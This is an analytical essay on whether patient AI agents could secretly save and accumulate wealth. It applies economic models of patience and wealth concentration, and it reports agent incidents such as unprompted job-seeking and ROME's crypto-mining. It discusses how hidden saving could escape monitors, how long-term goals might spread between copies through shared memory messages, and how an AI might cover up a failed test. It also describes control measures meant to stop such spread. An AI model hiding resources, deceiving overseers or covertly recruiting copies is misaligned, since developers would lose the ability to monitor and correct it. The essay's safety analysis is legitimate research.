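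Axios mentions another case that might come closer. Dan Botero, an engineer at the AI company Anon, built an agent with OpenClaw, a tool for running AI assistants, and the agent decided without prompting to look for a job. Axios does not report whether the agent found one, why it wanted to earn money or what it did with any pay. The agent may have been starting to save, or it may have been trying to pay for the computing power it was using that day.

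Four examples are too few to show that no agent has ever saved money for itself. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published assessments of its models, three from an OpenAI post and two that companies shared anonymously. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

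### Why slow accumulation would be hard to see

Even an AI disposed to save might do nothing unusual in most tests. Investing earns almost nothing during a two-hour task, so patient and impatient agents have the same reason to ignore it. A patient agent would behave differently only if it could leave the money somewhere and expected to come back for it.

Closed environments usually take away that opportunity. A dollar in Vending-Bench 2 disappears when the simulation stops, so a patient agent that understood this would have no reason to hide it. An agent that wrongly believed the simulation was real might try to hide money, but could do so only if the simulation included somewhere to put it. ROME and the OpenAI model could reach outside computers, which may be why their cases came to light as real incidents. OpenAI has since added safeguards to prevent live internet access in similar situations.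 These make theft less likely, but researchers will learn less from later tests about what a model would do with access.

Many agents also start each job without any memory of the previous one, so an agent that put $500 in an account might not know about it on the next job. It could leave a note for its later self, but a monitor might read the note. Longer-running agents can lose track of plans too. Luna wrote a policy on staff attendance, lost track of it, and did nothing for months about a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Andon Labs eventually had to prompt Luna to search its memory.

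Forgetting has the same effect as removal risk in the growth calculation. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance each month of keeping track of its savings, it has a 16 per cent chance of still doing so after three years. This adds about 62 per cent a year to its effective discount rate, so a 30 per cent return would not be worth waiting for, even if its goal did not discount the future at all. An agent that spends immediately may therefore be allowing for its poor memory, and the same model might start to save if developers gave it reliable records.

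Seeing no secret saving in a test is stronger evidence that a model wouldn't save when the test was more likely to reveal saving. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model would save secretly if it could, and then sees no saving in 20 independent tests. If each test had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a model that would save, the researcher's estimate should fall to about 1 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, the estimate should fall only to 45 per cent. If the tests gave the model nothing it could keep, the estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

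Monitoring also finds some kinds of behaviour more easily than others. ROME's mining set off alarms because it produced unusual network traffic, whereas an agent diverting a small part of a shop's income each month might produce only payments that looked like ordinary expenses. OpenAI took 91 days to notice a single fee, which suggests that even a recorded act can go unseen for some time. But hidden saving would create more records the longer it lasted, and an auditor who looked for one false payment might find the rest.

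The San Francisco shop avoids several of these limitations, because Luna handles real money, has worked for months and can store information from one day to the next. But an automatic system continuously checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts Andon Labs to any breach, so a patient agent might wait for a less closely watched job. The shop is also losing money, so Luna has no profits to divert.

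## Whether a few patient systems would end up with most of the wealth

Suppose one AI system in a million has a goal that extends decades ahead, while the rest care only about their current task. If each received the same sum of money, the short-sighted systems would soon spend theirs, while the patient one would keep investing. The goals of a typical AI might then matter little, because the patient system would end up with the money. For almost a century, economists have debated whether the same could happen among people.

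### Ramsey's conjecture

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey imagined a country of families that live forever and can all borrow and lend at the same interest rate. Each family discounts the future at a constant rate, but some are more patient than others. Ramsey asked what the country would look like once every family's spending had stopped changing.

A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate gains by putting off some of its spending, so it spends a little more each year. Its spending rises until more would add nothing to its happiness, a point Ramsey called bliss and assumed a finite income could provide. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate runs down its savings and then borrows, until the interest payments leave it just enough to live on. Ramsey concluded that society would divide into "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident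 at the subsistence level". If 10 per cent of families were thrifty, and bliss required $500,000 a year and subsistence $10,000, they would receive 85 per cent of the country's income.

This argument describes a steady state, in which nothing changes, but doesn't show that a country would ever reach it. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, assumed that households can't borrow and proved that there is only one steady state. In it, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

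The most patient household ends up with the capital because capital earns less as there is more of it. If that household has a discount rate of 1 per cent, it keeps saving until capital earns only 1 per cent a year after wear and tear. A household with a discount rate of 5 per cent would rather spend its money than hold something that earns 1 per cent, so it ends up with no capital.

*On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger 2013) uses a model in which, as in Ramsey's, households can change their spending at any moment. It proves that, from any starting point, the most patient household eventually owns everything and keeps it, even if it began with nothing but its wages. The proof does not show how long this takes. Ramsey thought that even a country where everyone was equally patient might need centuries to reach its long-run equilibrium, since nobody can save a great deal in a short time.

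Ramsey's thrifty class can include many families, because each stops saving when it reaches bliss. Mitra and Sorger's households always want more, so only the most patient one keeps any capital. An AI that needed a fund of $2 million to guard its score forever would be more like one of Ramsey's families, because it would stop saving at that amount and leave the rest of the economy to others.

### Two owners

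The speed at which wealth concentrates depends on how far apart the owners' discount rates are. Suppose two owners live off their capital, earn the same return r, and each spend a share of their wealth every year equal to their discount rate, which is 1 per cent for the patient owner and 5 per cent for the rival. The patient owner's wealth grows at r − 1 per cent a year and the rival's at r − 5 per cent, so the ratio of the patient owner's wealth to the rival's grows by 4 per cent a year, whatever the return is.

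If the patient owner starts with 1 per cent of the total, it has one dollar for every 99 of the rival's, and reaching half takes ln(99) ÷ 0.04, or about 115 years. Against a rival with a discount rate of 100 per cent, it takes ln(99) ÷ 0.99, or about 4.6 years.

| Rival's discount rate | Years to reach half, starting with 1 per cent | Years to reach half, starting with a millionth |
|---|---|---|
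| 2% | 460 | 1,380 |
| 5% | 115 | 345 |
| 50% | 9.4 | 28 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 14 |

A patient AI that starts with a millionth of the wealth instead of a hundredth needs only three times as long to gain most of it, so a small starting share does little to stop it in the long run. The patience of its rivals matters more. The short times in the table apply to rivals that spend almost everything they get, such as AIs with near-term goals, but those AIs own hardly anything. People, companies and foundations hold the wealth that would give an AI power, and many of them are far more patient. To end up with most of the wealth, a patient AI would have to be more patient than all of them. A foundation that spent only half a per cent of its wealth each year would gradually overtake an AI with a discount rate of 1 per cent.

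### Where the result breaks down

The two-owner calculation assumes equal returns, and a fairly small difference can cancel the effect of patience. If the rival earns four percentage points more each year, it keeps its share forever. Luck can also offset patience for a while. If the rival's investments double once and the patient owner's don't, the patient owner needs 17 years to regain its earlier share.

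Stachurski and Toda's *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (2018) studies economies in which incomes rise and fall unpredictably. It shows that if people live forever, save at a risk-free return and have constant discount factors, wealth is no more concentrated at the top than income. In reality, wealth is more concentrated than income, so at least one of these conditions must fail. Dropping any one of them, including risk-free saving, can produce fortunes as extreme as real ones. A very rich owner may therefore have been lucky with risky investments, without being especially patient.

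Mitra and Sorger also assume that every household takes the return on capital as given. That is reasonable for a household with a small share of the capital but odd for one that owns everything. A sole owner could raise its return by investing less. If the return rose above 5 per cent, the household with a discount rate of 5 per cent would start saving again.

Insecure property slows the process much more. Suppose the patient owner faces a 3 per cent yearly risk of losing everything. This raises its effective discount rate, so it should spend 4 per cent of its wealth each year instead of 1 per cent. Its growth advantage over the rival that spends 5 per cent shrinks to one percentage point, and it needs about 460 years to reach half of the wealth. The chance that it keeps its wealth for that long is about one in a million.

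The owner, or equally patient heirs, must also last long enough to build up the fortune. Ramsey considered people who don't care about their heirs, start work with no capital and have spent everything by the time they die. A patient person saves when young and spends the savings in old age, so no family builds up a fortune over the generations. In *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998), people leave their wealth to their heirs, but each heir's patience is random. More patient people are richer on average, but they don't end up with everything. If owners last 30 years, the 115 years would need almost four owners, so a patient founder would need three patient heirs in a row. If one heir in ten is patient, the chance of that is one in a thousand.

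Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add people who join the economy with no capital and whom the existing households don't plan for. The most patient households may still end up with all the capital, but there is also a stable outcome in which less patient people keep some. This is probably because newcomers without savings keep capital scarce, so its return stays higher. For example, if the most patient household has a discount rate of 1 per cent, the next has 2 per cent and the return settles at 3 per cent, both have a reason to save. Bouché and Pakhnin show that government debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move an economy from the first outcome to the second, so ordinary policy can affect whether wealth concentrates.

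Impatient people end up worse off when they can borrow than under Becker's ban on borrowing, which leaves them their wages. Mitra and Sorger describe a 1982 result by the economist Truman Bewley for an economy in which people can borrow freely. After some finite time, everyone but the most patient has nothing to spend, because they have borrowed against their future wages and everything they earn goes to their lenders.

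If households make decisions once per period instead of continuously, the most patient one need not end up with everything, even without any change in who owns what or how long they live. Mitra and Sorger cite an example by Michael Stern in which impatient households keep returning to a positive amount of capital. In another, by Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2012), the most patient household runs out of capital again and again. This can happen because more capital may bring its owners less income. If 100 machines earn $10 each and 200 earn only $4 each, doubling the stock reduces the owners' income from $1,000 to $800. Convergence to the most patient household owning everything is guaranteed if income from capital always rises with the amount of capital, and *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* describes later work that weakens this condition. These examples matter less for AI than insecure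 property does, because an AI managing investments could adjust them at any moment, which is closer to Mitra and Sorger's continuous model.

### An AI that can't own anything

Several of these assumptions fail for an AI that can't legally own anything. Any account it controls belongs to somebody else, who can close it. It has no wages of its own, so it can't start from nothing as Mitra and Sorger's patient household can. Developers will replace it, perhaps with a model that has different goals, much as a patient founder may have an impatient heir. It can't grow rich by lending to impatient people, because it can't make them repay.

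Equal returns are doubtful too. A patient AI hiding money might have to pay a human accomplice or avoid any investment that requires proof of identity. If this cost it four percentage points a year, it would lose its whole advantage over a rival with a discount rate of 5 per cent. It might be a much better investor than its rivals and grow rich despite these costs, but then its wealth would come from skill, and an equally skilled but less patient AI could nearly match it for years.

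These obstacles apply to an AI acting for itself. A person or foundation with a patient goal could legally own the money and hire an AI to manage it, and so avoid nearly all of them. The AI's own patience would matter only if the owner stopped checking what it did. Property rights for AIs, which Barnett and Assadi favour, would also remove many of the obstacles, but AIs would still face competition from patient people and institutions.

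So the wealth argument doesn't currently give much reason to ignore what the typical AI wants. It would be much stronger if AIs owned property securely for decades, most of them spent what they earned, and new ones didn't keep arriving.

### Long-term goals that spread between copies

Patience can also become more common without anyone getting richer. Stefanski and Trew (2019) use this to explain why risk-free interest rates have fallen over thousands of years. Patient people tend to have more children, and children tend to resemble their parents, so each generation is slightly more patient than the one before.

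Redwood Research makes a similar argument about copies of an AI. Suppose a developer runs thousands of copies that want only a high score on their current task, and one of them comes to want something in the distant future. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more workers, so that copy has a reason to win others over. It could leave messages in shared memory files, chat channels or code that other copies will read. If the developer keeps training the AI on that copy's work, the copy might also influence the training. The other copies have much less reason to protect their goal or win converts, so the long-term goal could spread even if it began in a single copy.

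The copy that differs from the others doesn't have to start out ambitious. An AI that hides a failed test may then have to hide the cover-up, and each new lie gives it more to lose if it is discovered. By the end of a long job, it might care a great deal about who reads the records next week, even though it began by caring only about its score.

As in Ramsey's conjecture, a small minority can win because it does more to secure its future position. But an impatient owner gives up wealth by spending it, while a copy that ignores the future keeps its goal unless someone changes it. A short-term goal also gives a copy some reason to resist that change. If a note in shared memory told a reward-seeker to spend half its time on another project, following the note would lower its score, and reporting it might raise the score.

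Spreading a goal also has a threshold that saving lacks. A patient owner gains ground on a less patient one however small the difference, but a goal keeps spreading only if each converted copy converts more than one other on average before its job ends. At 1.5 conversions per copy, one copy leads to about 10,000 new converts in the 23rd round. At 0.9, the goal dies out after reaching about ten copies on average, including the first. Developers who cut the rate from 1.5 to 0.75 would therefore stop the spread without catching every message.

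Redwood Research's only example of a trait spreading is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. Redwood attributes this to character traits that began by chance and then spread. The example suggests that a strange trait can become common among copies, but it gives no evidence that long-term goals spread better than short-term ones, because the trait was a name and a persona, not a plan for the future. The copies might also have been responding to the same instructions or users rather than to one another.

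Patience could also slow the spread. An AI that wants influence in twenty years has a strong reason not to be caught, and every message it leaves for another copy could give it away, so it might do better to wait for a channel that nobody reads. If two copies developed different long-term goals, they could compete for converts, and each would have a reason to expose the other. Redwood Research presents the argument as speculation. It considers this the most plausible way for AIs running inside a developer to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, though it finds all the options implausible.

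A goal that did spread would also give short-lived copies a reason to save money together. Developers have the best chance of stopping the spread while most copies don't yet share the goal. Redwood Research suggests limiting communication that people can't read, rewording messages before a monitoring copy sees them, using monitors that keep no memory from one check to the next, and testing AIs for misaligned goals throughout their use, not only before release.

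It also proposes a test in which people playing a misaligned AI control only a small, perhaps random, share of an AI's actions and try to cause a safety failure elsewhere, for example by getting other copies to adopt their goal. Safety tests usually treat every action of the AI as possibly hostile, so they can't show whether hostility would spread from a few copies to the rest.
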